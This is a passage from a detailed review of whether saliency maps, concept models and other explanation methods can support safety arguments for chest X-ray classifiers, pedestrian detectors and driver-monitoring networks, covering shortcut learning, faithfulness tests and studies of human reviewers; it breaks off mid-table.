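The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the ordinary test. It did not improve in Indiana, where its scores were lower. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores in the last column are imprecise. The experiment is still strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers varied only how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

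Heat maps played a smaller part. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the frame. But the maps divided each image into 49 squares, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Cropping the corners, as the fictional company did, would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital.

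A network could also tell with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The researchers found the likely reason only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, so air appeared white. A heat map is poorly suited to showing a difference that affects every pixel.

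### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

Researchers often check saliency maps by comparing them with the diseased areas radiologists have marked. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods this way, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. They used 10,675 X-rays from a dataset on collapsed lungs and 14,863 from one on pneumonia.

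Their measure treats each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the marked area. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside it, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks directly on the radiologists' markings. They also averaged all the markings from the training and validation images into one fixed map and used it for every patient.

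| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map contains no information about the patient or the classifier, yet only XRAI beat it by a statistically significant margin. So a map can match radiologists' markings fairly well just because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest.

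XRAI failed when Arun and colleagues repeated the test with random weights, because its maps stayed more similar to the originals than the maps of two randomly chosen images usually are to each other. Training improved the maps' overlap with the disease, so the weights had some influence. But a company that chose its method by overlap alone would have picked XRAI, even though it failed a basic check of faithfulness.

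*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a human benchmark. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists independently marked the same images. The researchers scored the second group and seven saliency methods against the first pair's markings. They measured overlap, on the same scale as in the traffic-sign study, and hit rate, the share of maps whose hottest point fell inside the marking.

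Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower, and had the most trouble with small or irregularly shaped findings. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The radiologists did not agree perfectly either: their highest average overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

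The main comparison covered only images on which the network had correctly found the abnormality, as the weld study did with its single radiograph. The comparison is therefore less informative about the maps a clinician would see when the network is wrong.

Later studies have found similar problems in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from three datasets without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none of the 150 pointed to the lesion's core. The paper promotes a competing design with its own maps, but this is still a poor result for Grad-CAM.

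### Is the map wrong or the network?

Poor overlap may mean that the network looked at the wrong part of the image, or that it looked at the right part and the map misreported it. Saporta and colleagues call the second possibility a "nightmare scenario", because developers might then reject a sound network. They conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell these cases apart from the overlap alone. The possible combinations are:

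| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the disease | Highlights the disease | May highlight something else, so a reviewer rejects a sound network |
| Network relies on a shortcut | Highlights the shortcut | May highlight the disease, so a reviewer accepts a defective network |

The bottom-right cell is the dangerous one for a safety case. Good overlap can also mislead when the map is faithful, because the model may be using a shortcut, such as the scanner's grain, in the same place as the disease.

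The network detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the marked device only 36% of the time. The network may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill. But Grad-CAM's grid was also far too coarse to trace a wire, with only 14 × 14 cells for images about 2,000 pixels wide. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution caused some of the poor results.

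They also found that the maps fitted better when the network was more confident, and suggest that the maps may be safer to use for confident positive outputs. But the correlation was weak, at 0.285 across all findings, and a confident network can still rely on shortcuts. The COVID-19 network was almost certain of a diagnosis that it based partly on a side marker.

Researchers can test the map separately by changing the image and checking whether the map changes along with the output. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, did this for seven methods, making subtle changes to X-rays from the public collection that Saporta and colleagues used. The correlation between changes in the output and changes in the map was at most 0.25. For a prototype from a commercial supplier, they found image changes that lowered the AUC by 8.6% without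 affecting the map, so a user who watched only the heat maps would not have noticed the drop in performance.

Another way is to build the map into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) describes a network that scores patches of an X-ray and draws its map from those scores. The paper compares the network with Grad-CAM on Saporta and colleagues' marked images. If the diagnosis is computed from the patch scores, poor overlap with the marked regions is evidence against the network, because no separate method could have distorted the map.

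Arun and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of training a network to mark where the disease is.

### A tissue map that doctors can inspect

A system for diagnosing eye disease takes this approach further by basing the diagnosis on the markings. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, three-dimensional images of the retina. A first network converts the scan into a map that labels the tissues. A second network receives only this map and calculates the probabilities of different diagnoses and levels of referral urgency. When the scan is unclear, copies of the first network can produce different maps, as different experts might.

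In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli (2019) turned the published results into a GSN argument. Its branch on performance compares the second network's referral decisions for 997 test patients with those of four retina specialists and four optometrists. From the scans alone, the network matched the two best specialists and outperformed the other six experts. When the experts also saw photographs of the eye and clinical notes, the network matched the best five and outperformed the other three.

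The branch on the first network contains the claim about explanation, which is that a clinician can readily view the tissue map. Picardi and Habli leave part of this branch undeveloped because nobody had yet shown how effective the display was for clinicians. They also point out that the system is transparent only up to the tissue map, so a clinician can see which tissues the first network found but not why the second network recommended an urgent referral.

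Even so, the tissue map is better evidence than a heat map. It is the second network's input, so nobody has to argue that it represents that input faithfully. A doctor can also check it against the scan for mistakes, which is a more definite task than judging whether a hot spot is in a sensible place. A mark on the scan can affect the referral only if it changes the tissue map.

The second network could still learn to recognise the scanner if, for example, the first network always drew one layer slightly too thick on scans from a particular scanner. This is the same problem as leakage in a concept bottleneck model. Picardi and Habli support the claim that the maps do not depend on the scanner by citing AUCs of 0.992 and 0.999 for urgent referrals on two types of scanner. These figures measure the final referrals, so they would stay high even if the second network had learned to compensate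 for errors in the maps. Comparing the maps themselves with experts' markings, separately for each scanner, would be more direct evidence.

Picardi and Habli limit their argument to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which supplied the data, and say that the argument does not directly address patient safety.

### The case for relying on validation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that, for individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to bring the clinician trust, transparency and reduced bias that supporters expect. It adds that the methods fail in ways that can mislead someone deciding about one patient. The paper recommends relying instead on rigorous validation, in which developers test a system thoroughly on data from the hospitals that supplied the training images and from other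 hospitals.

The localisation studies help explain why a single map can give false reassurance: a radiologist cannot tell from the screen whether it is one of the unfaithful ones. An error rate measured over thousands of patients has the advantage of not requiring anyone to interpret the network's reasons.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) cautions against requiring explanations of black-box medical systems, since such explanations would currently have to be post-hoc. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) object to the claim that an unexplained model's trustworthiness can't be assessed, since accuracy should presumably count towards it.

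In the fictional X-ray company's safety case, this means testing at many hospitals to strengthen G2, the claim about the share of pneumonias flagged, and no longer using heat maps to support G3. The COVID-19 and pneumonia studies partly support this approach, since tests at other hospitals exposed both failures before anyone had to interpret a heat map.

Recent reviews suggest that the criticism still applies. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) reports that post-hoc explanation methods dominate current clinical AI. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that such explanations are unstable, have limited fidelity to the model and lack clinical validation. It warns that clinicians and developers turn to them to restore confidence just when a system performs unreliably on new data.

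### When the test hospitals share the shortcut

The main weakness of validation is that the test data may contain the same shortcut as the training data. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. A network could learn that portable scans are more likely to show pneumonia, and this would be true at many hospitals.

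In an invented example, a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients. 120 of the 300 patients scanned with a portable machine have pneumonia, as do 35 of the other 700. A network that flagged every portable scan and nothing else would catch 77% of the pneumonias and correctly leave 79% of the patients without pneumonia unflagged, for an AUC of 0.78. It would score about the same at any hospital with similar patients and scanning practices. But it would miss all 35 pneumonias among the patients who could walk to the scanner, whose illness may be less obvious to the staff.

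DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays passed through the body, could still do so at new hospitals. The difference in patients' positions between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore account for some of the COVID-19 network's score of 0.76 on the Spanish images. The researchers conclude that testing at other hospitals is not enough, and that explainable AI should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

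The apparent conflict with Ghassemi and colleagues comes mostly from the two groups having different uses in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues are concerned with a clinician who has one explanation for one patient. DeGrave and colleagues were auditing a model, could examine many images, and checked what they found by altering the X-rays. The remaining disagreement is about whether better validation could find shared shortcuts without explanations.

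Testing can often reveal known shortcuts. In the portable scanner example, an evaluator who scored the two groups of patients separately would get an AUC of 0.5 in each. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both kinds in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a tool that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests images for people to review.

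These checks work only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute or built a detector for it. Hospitals record scanner type but are unlikely to record how high a patient's shoulders sit in the frame. DeGrave and colleagues tested the shoulders because their saliency maps had highlighted them.

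## What have explanations contributed to safety arguments for driving?

Researchers can directly test an explanation of a network that steers a car by moving the objects the explanation highlights and checking whether the steering changes. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, ran this test on PilotNet, a research system from the chip company NVIDIA. PilotNet takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. It learned from images recorded while people drove, each paired with the driver's command, without engineers specifying what a lane marking was.

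### Moving the objects that PilotNet highlights

PilotNet has five convolutional layers that pick out patterns in the image, followed by three fully connected layers that its designers intended as the steering controller. To find what they call salient objects, Bojarski and colleagues average the activations in each convolutional layer into a single grid. They enlarge the top grid to the size of the one below, multiply the two cell by cell, and repeat this down to the image. A spot with average activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in three layers would score 0.36, and a spot with no activation in any one of them would score zero.

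The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On one road without markings they highlighted the parked cars, and on another the grass at the roadside. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, never appeared in the training data.

But the calculation never uses the fully connected layers. Replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would make PilotNet's steering useless but leave the map unchanged. The method would therefore fail the first stage of the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues later ran on other saliency maps. Taken alone, the map shows what the convolutional layers respond to, which may include things that have no effect on the steering.

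The shift test addresses this problem. The researchers marked every pixel above a threshold in the map, widened the marked area by 30 pixels, and slid only that area sideways. Then they slid only the background, and finally the whole image. Across 200 images, sliding the marked area changed the median steering command in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole image. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect.

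The shift test is stronger evidence than the map because it measures PilotNet's output and could have contradicted the map. If the convolutional layers had responded to billboards that had no effect on the controller, the map would have highlighted the billboards, but shifting them would not have changed the output. Shifting the background served as a control, because a network that was merely disrupted by unnatural images would probably have reacted to both kinds of shift.

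The result supports a claim such as "in ordinary scenes, the steering depends mainly on the highlighted regions". It provides little evidence about rare scenes, because the researchers report a median. If a billboard controlled the steering in 20 of the 200 images, the median might barely change. They also chose the 30-pixel margin by experiment. A wider margin makes the test easier to pass because it includes more of the scene. They could have measured this effect by also sliding random regions of the same size, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays. PilotNet would pass even if it steered towards parked cars, since the test measures whether the steering changes, not whether it is safe.

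*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version of PilotNet that outputs a path for the car to follow. Its designers avoided splitting the task into modules because hand-made interfaces between modules can lose information that a later stage needs. However, safety engineers would normally check a system at those interfaces, for example by comparing its list of detected pedestrians with the pedestrians who were really there. An end-to-end network like PilotNet produces no such list, so engineers have to rely more on tests like the pixel shift. The designers expect PilotNet to improve safety in combination with "diverse and redundant systems", and the safety case would then not rest on PilotNet alone.

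### Do body parts belong to people?

When a driving system has a separate pedestrian detector, engineers can state rules about its output. KI Absicherung (roughly, "AI safeguarding"), a German consortium project funded by the federal economics ministry, set out to build a safety argument for such a detector. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid used funding from the project to test two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, against the rule that heads and limbs usually belong to a person.

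These detectors draw boxes around people but do not report body parts. If a detector's inner layers represent an arm where it has drawn no box, it has probably missed someone, perhaps because a parked car hides the rest of the body. Schwalbe and colleagues attached small concept models to the inner layers to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, without changing the detector. These models are similar to the concept vectors described earlier, and each gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1.

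Fuzzy logic extends ordinary logic to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Let a be the degree to which a pixel shows a body part, and b the detector's confidence that the pixel lies in a box around a person. In one version, called product logic, the rule "if body part, then person" has the truth value

1 − a + ab

The alarm for the pixel is 1 minus this value, which simplifies to a(1 − b). Here are three invented pixels, with ordinary yes-or-no logic at a threshold of 0.5 for comparison:

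| Body part (a) | Person (b) | Alarm, yes-or-no logic | Alarm, product logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the concept model gives an intermediate score for an arm, and the detector gives a score near zero for a person. Yes-or-no logic ignores the possible arm, while product logic raises a moderate alarm.

To score a whole image, the researchers average the alarm over windows of 33 × 33 pixels, each about as tall as a typical head in their data, and take the highest average. This stops a single stray pixel from raising an alarm. They count an image as faulty if people the detector missed fill at least half of a window.

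They also calculate a consistency score for each detector, the average truth value of the rule over the test images. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the version of the logic, and EfficientDet between 0.975 and 0.988. High scores like these are weak evidence for a safety case, because an "if" rule counts as true wherever its condition is false, and most pixels show no body part. If limbs covered 2% of an image and the detector missed every person in it, the image would still score 0.98. The score is useful for comparing two detectors on the same images, and here the more accurate detector did score higher.

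### How many missed pedestrians does the rule catch?

With fuzzy logic, the alarm detected faulty images with an AUC of 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet. Yes-or-no logic did only slightly worse, at 0.62 and 0.67. Fuzzy logic made more difference when the researchers left the alarm threshold at its default of 0.5 instead of tuning it.

Schwalbe and colleagues highlight a setting for EfficientDet with a recall of at least 0.98 and a precision of at least 0.60. This is less impressive because the published scores for EfficientDet imply that about 57% to 60% of the images are faulty, so an alarm that flagged every image would have a recall of 1 and a precision of almost 0.60. The paper gives the share of faulty images as 27.7%, which fits its scores for Mask R-CNN but not those for EfficientDet.

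Out of 1,000 images, 580 of them faulty, the alarm at the highlighted setting would flag about 947, including 379 of the 420 sound ones, so a car that reacted to every alarm would hardly be able to drive. Of the 53 images left unflagged, 12 would be faulty.

A stricter setting, with a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.1, is more informative. The alarm would flag about 61 of the 1,000 images, 58 of them faulty. It would miss nine out of ten faulty images, but so few of its alarms would be false that a car could slow down at every one. In Burton's classification, this makes the rule a possible, though partial, safety measure during operation.

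The weak link is the concept models. The researchers measured how well each predicted body part overlapped with the true one:

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Rough labels may explain some of this, because the researchers derived the true regions from single marked points on each body. Even so, a rule about wrists is of little use if the concept model rarely finds them.

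Even with better concept models, the body parts would still come from the same network whose mistakes they are supposed to reveal. If the inner layers do not represent a pedestrian at all, the box and the limbs are both missing, so the rule holds and the alarm does not go off. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The alarm can catch a pedestrian who is partly represented in the inner layers but missing from the output. A second sensor would be better placed to catch pedestrians the inner layers miss entirely.

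Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part, to find false boxes, those drawn where nobody stands. The AUC was mostly above 0.92, and as high as 0.99. But only 0.03% of EfficientDet's boxes and 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's were false. At a rate of 0.03%, even if an alarm caught every false box and flagged just 1% of the real ones, 97% of the boxes it flagged would be real.

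The rule was more useful for finding failures. In the images with the lowest consistency, the researchers found that EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN sometimes draws too small a box around a person when an object visually cuts them in two. Engineers can respond to either finding by adding suitable training images. The paper warns that a broken rule does not always mean an error, and that rules about anatomy can carry their writers' assumptions about bodies, which might lead to unfair safety guarantees.

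### A detector built from prototypes

The concept models had to work with what the detectors had already learned. In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), at the carmaker Stellantis and the German Aerospace Center, instead built interpretability into the detector from the start. They wanted to restore the traceability that aviation software standards demand and ordinary networks lack.

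Their detector learns a few prototypes, which are reference points in the space of its internal activations. For each position in the image, it calculates the distance d between the activations there and each prototype, and converts it to a similarity:

log[(d + 1) / (d + 0.0001)]

A perfect match scores about 9.2, and a distance of 1 scores about 0.7. The detector reports a pedestrian where the weighted similarities are high enough. During training, one loss term pulls activations at pedestrian centres towards the prototypes, and another pushes background activations away from them.

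The researchers then wrote six low-level requirements, such as "the latent space (the space of activations) shall be explicitly structured", and traced each one to the parts of the network and the source code that implement it. This formally achieves traceability, but the trace is not very informative. The prototypes appear under all six requirements, so an engineer who found a defective prototype would not learn which requirement it violated. None of the requirements refers to a hazard, and they cover only the last steps of the calculation. The feature extractor, which turns pixels into activations, remains uninterpretable, as the researchers acknowledge.

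Making the detector interpretable did not obviously worsen its performance. The standard measure for pedestrian detectors is the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image. The rate was 13.8% with four prototypes and 14.9% for a comparable detector without prototypes. The full version of the detector without prototypes, which includes refinements that the researchers left out for a fair comparison, reached 11.0%.

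As evidence that the requirements hold, Feifel and colleagues offer plots of activations from 16 images and a comparison of similarities over the whole validation set. Correct detections lie close to the prototypes, and the background lies further away. They call this evidence qualitative and say that a conclusive safety argument needs numerical results from tests derived from the requirements.

### Feifel's safety argument

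Feifel tried to supply the numbers in a dissertation defended in December 2025, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025). It sets out a GSN argument, which in outline runs:

- Pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate.
  - The developers have mitigated the risk of missing clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground. *Evidence: detection metrics.*
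  - The developers have mitigated the risk of failures due to weaknesses in the network.
    - The network is inherently interpretable. *Evidence: assurance metrics.*
    - It generalises from synthetic to real images. *Evidence: assurance metrics.*
    - It is robust, and its uncertainty is known. *(Undeveloped)*
  - The developers have dealt with the remaining detection errors. *(Undeveloped)*

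The goal about foreground pedestrians is the most closely connected to a hazard. "Foreground" means within 24 metres, which Feifel takes as an automated car's stopping distance from 30 km/h. "Background" extends to 48 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h. Like the standard measure, the metric averages miss rates, but it counts only clearly visible pedestrians in one of these zones. It sets the nine thresholds by the number of "ghost" detections, which are false detections unrelated to any real pedestrian.

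The dissertation evaluates the prototype detector and a newer design that replaces the unnamed prototypes with concept vectors for heads, torsos, arms and legs. Feifel had found the prototypes hard to interpret because it was unclear what distinguished the five pedestrians closest to one prototype from those closest to another. The main results compare each interpretable detector with an ordinary detector that uses the same feature extractor. MDLA and HRNet are two designs for that extractor.

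| Interpretable detector | Images | Foreground misses: ordinary | Foreground misses: interpretable | Background misses: ordinary | Background misses: interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, MDLA | Real | 1.16% | 0.16% | 3.07% | 3.66% |
| Body parts, MDLA | Synthetic | 2.71% | 2.44% | 1.95% | 1.69% |
| Body parts, HRNet | Synthetic | 3.24% | 3.38% | 1.79% | 1.92% |

The largest improvement comes from prototypes in the foreground, but the real test images contain only 416 clearly visible foreground pedestrians, so a difference of one percentage point is about four people. Changes unrelated to interpretability had effects at least as large. When Feifel retrained the ordinary MDLA detector and used the new metric to choose which saved version to keep, its foreground rate fell from 2.61% to 1.16%. An ordinary detector with HRNet reached 0.08%, half the prototype detector's rate.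 Feifel chose the saved versions by their scores on the same images used for the results, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

The results for body parts depend on the feature extractor and on how many false detections one accepts. At 0.1 ghost detections per image, the body-part detector missed 2.06% of foreground pedestrians and its ordinary counterpart missed 2.26%. At one false detection of any kind per image, the body-part detector missed more, 1.92% compared with 1.73%. Interpretability seems to have neither helped nor hurt detection much.

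### What well-separated clusters prove

The assurance metrics are meant to show that the network's internal activations have the intended structure. The most important one measures how tightly the activations for each body part cluster around their concept vector, compared with their distance from the background. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (perfect separation). When the metric was set to be sensitive to outliers, the concept-based detector scored 0.91 and the ordinary one −0.19. Large shifts in colour lowered the concept-based detector's score by 0.11, and changes in brightness had no effect.

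The clusters are good evidence that the training did what its designer intended. But the argument uses them to support a claim about reduced risk, which needs more evidence, and the miss rates barely changed. Feifel cites earlier research that links such structure to better robustness and generalisation, but the robustness branch of the argument is still undeveloped.

The dissertation also tests whether activations for correctly identified body parts lie closer to their concept vectors than background activations do. The difference was statistically significant for every body part. However, the detector identifies a body part exactly when the activations are close enough to its concept vector, so selecting correct identifications also selects small distances. Even a poor detector would very likely have passed this test.

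The evidence on generalisation is more useful because it counts missed people. Feifel trained detectors on synthetic street scenes, where a computer can label every arm and leg automatically, and tested them on real ones:

| Detector | Training images | Foreground misses | Approximate number out of 416 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with body-part output | Synthetic | 11.74% | 49 |
| Concept-based | Synthetic | 9.98% | 42 |
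| Concept-based, adapted | Synthetic, plus unlabelled real images | 3.09% | 13 |
| Ordinary, with body-part output | Labelled real images | 0.24% | 1 |

The concept vectors account for only a small part of the improvement, and most of it came with the unlabelled real images. The adapted detector still missed about 13 times as many people as an ordinary detector trained on labelled real images. The improvement shows progress on generalisation, but it does not seem to justify the claim that the developers have mitigated the risk.

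The last table has no row for a concept-based detector trained on labelled real images, but *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group by Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, reports results for one. That detector had a log-average miss rate of 14.2%, against 9.0% for the ordinary detector with body-part output. Its overlap with the true regions was 67% for torsos and 70% for legs, but zero for heads. It had not learned heads at all, although its design included a concept vector for them. An assessor would discover this only by checking each concept separately.

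The researchers connected with KI Absicherung do not claim to have finished the safety argument. Schwalbe and colleagues say their method has the same limits as any data-based test, including doubts about whether the data are representative. Feifel calls the argument in the dissertation "initial" and notes that, despite a vast amount of work, nobody has established a widely accepted safety concept for automated driving.

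### Grouping failures by cause

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) use heat maps to sort a network's known failures by cause, whereas the work discussed so far uses explanations mainly to show that a network is sound. They worked with IEE, a company that makes driver-monitoring systems. One such system works out where a driver is looking, so that the car can react if the driver is not watching the road.

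A test may produce thousands of failures, more than engineers can study. A method called HUDD applies Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to every failure. It uses the relevance scores of neurons in an inner layer instead of the pixels, so irrelevant details such as the image background have less influence. It then measures the distance between each pair of failures and merges similar ones into clusters.

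Suppose a layer had only two neurons and three failures had the relevance scores (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the first two is 0.14, while the third is about 1 away from both. HUDD would put the first two in one cluster, and an engineer would look for something those two images have in common. HUDD also chooses the layer and the number of clusters automatically by looking for compact clusters.

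Spectral Relevance Analysis, which exposed the horse tags, groups heat maps in a similar way, but HUDD considers only failures, so each of its clusters points to something that went wrong.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. The inspection figures in this table assume that an engineer looks at five images per cluster:

| Task | Failures | Clusters | Share of failures inspected | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after HUDD | Accuracy after best alternative |
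|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

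In some of the clusters for gaze direction, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the eye pointed almost exactly between two of the eight directions that the network could report. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the developers had not defined. More training on the existing directions would not fix that last fault, because the mistake was in the specification, so the engineers would have to add a new output.

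To check the clusters more systematically, the researchers used simulated images, for which they knew every setting, such as the angle of the head. They listed conditions likely to cause errors and counted a cluster as explained if its images were similar in one of these respects and their average was close to a risky value. The explained clusters made up 87% of those for gaze direction (13 of 15), 57% for closed eyes (8 of 14) and 88% for head pose (15 of 17). They left out the facial landmarks because they could not list the risky conditions in advance.

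The criterion is fairly lenient. For gaze angle, the risky values are the borders between neighbouring directions, and "close" means within a quarter of the distance from one border to the next. Half of all angles are that close to a border, so a cluster of similar angles would meet this condition half the time by chance, and it could also qualify through several other settings. However, some clusters that failed the check did have an obvious common feature. Two of the head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which were absent from the training images.

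### From clusters to a hazard analysis

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training images. It selects unlabelled images whose heat maps are close to those of known failures, and engineers label only these. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points after retraining, but most of the gain came from having more images. Retraining on the same number of newly labelled images, chosen without heat maps, did almost as well, and HUDD's advantage over the best alternative was 0.3 to 2.1 points.

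The clustering may not need heat maps either. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which builds on HUDD, notes that comparing heat maps takes a lot of computation for large layers. Its method, SAFE, groups the failing images by features that a separate, pretrained network extracts. The resulting clusters show what the images have in common, which may differ from what the failing network relied on. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 variants of HUDD and SAFE.

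For a hazard analysis, either kind of cluster may be good enough. The engineer needs to know when the system fails, for example when the driver's head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible, to plan a countermeasure such as a camera at a different angle. This is close to the chain from cause to effect that Priyadershi and colleagues find missing from SHAP's ranked lists. As in debugging, the heat maps only have to hint at a condition, which the engineer can check by simulating more images of it.

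The same clusters cannot show that a network is safe, because they contain only failures that testing has already found. If no driver in the test set wore sunglasses, for example, HUDD could not reveal failures caused by sunglasses. Fahmy and colleagues point out that clustering does make rare conditions easier to notice, since a handful of similar failures can form their own cluster instead of being lost in an average.

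*HUDD* (2022), a later paper on the tool, suggests that engineers can use this kind of retraining to demonstrate that they took measures to improve safety. This would show what the engineers did, but the network could still fail often. The head-pose network, for example, was still wrong on 32% of its test images after retraining.

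## Can human reviewers judge explanations reliably?

Even a faithful explanation supports a safety claim only if someone correctly judges that the features it identifies are appropriate. An assessor makes this judgement about a whole model before deployment and can study many explanations, whereas a clinician or driver sees one explanation at a time and has to decide about that case. G3, the claim that the X-ray network's output depends on the lungs, relies on the assessor's judgement, but most experiments put people in the clinician's position.

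### Testers who would not reject a defective model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) report the experiment closest to an assessor's review. They asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

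One model was sound. Others had an obvious fault, such as random weights in the last layer or training on random labels. The shortcut model had learned from pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas. These are the average ratings:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Shortcut model | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

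Testers firmly rejected the models with obvious faults, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The shortcut model was harder to catch because the researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds, where its predictions would mostly have been right. For each kind of map, most testers said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not reject this model as firmly as the obviously faulty ones, and some recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, it scored slightly higher than the sound model, though the difference may be due to chance.

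The testers were not professional assessors, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. But the group got a similar result in its 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, which had 200 participants.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In some of them, people saw a bird photograph with a network's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species, so participants had to use the explanation. A useful explanation would make people doubt wrong predictions much more often than correct ones:

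| Explanation | Wrong predictions doubted | Correct predictions doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| BagNet | 42.4% | 24.4% |
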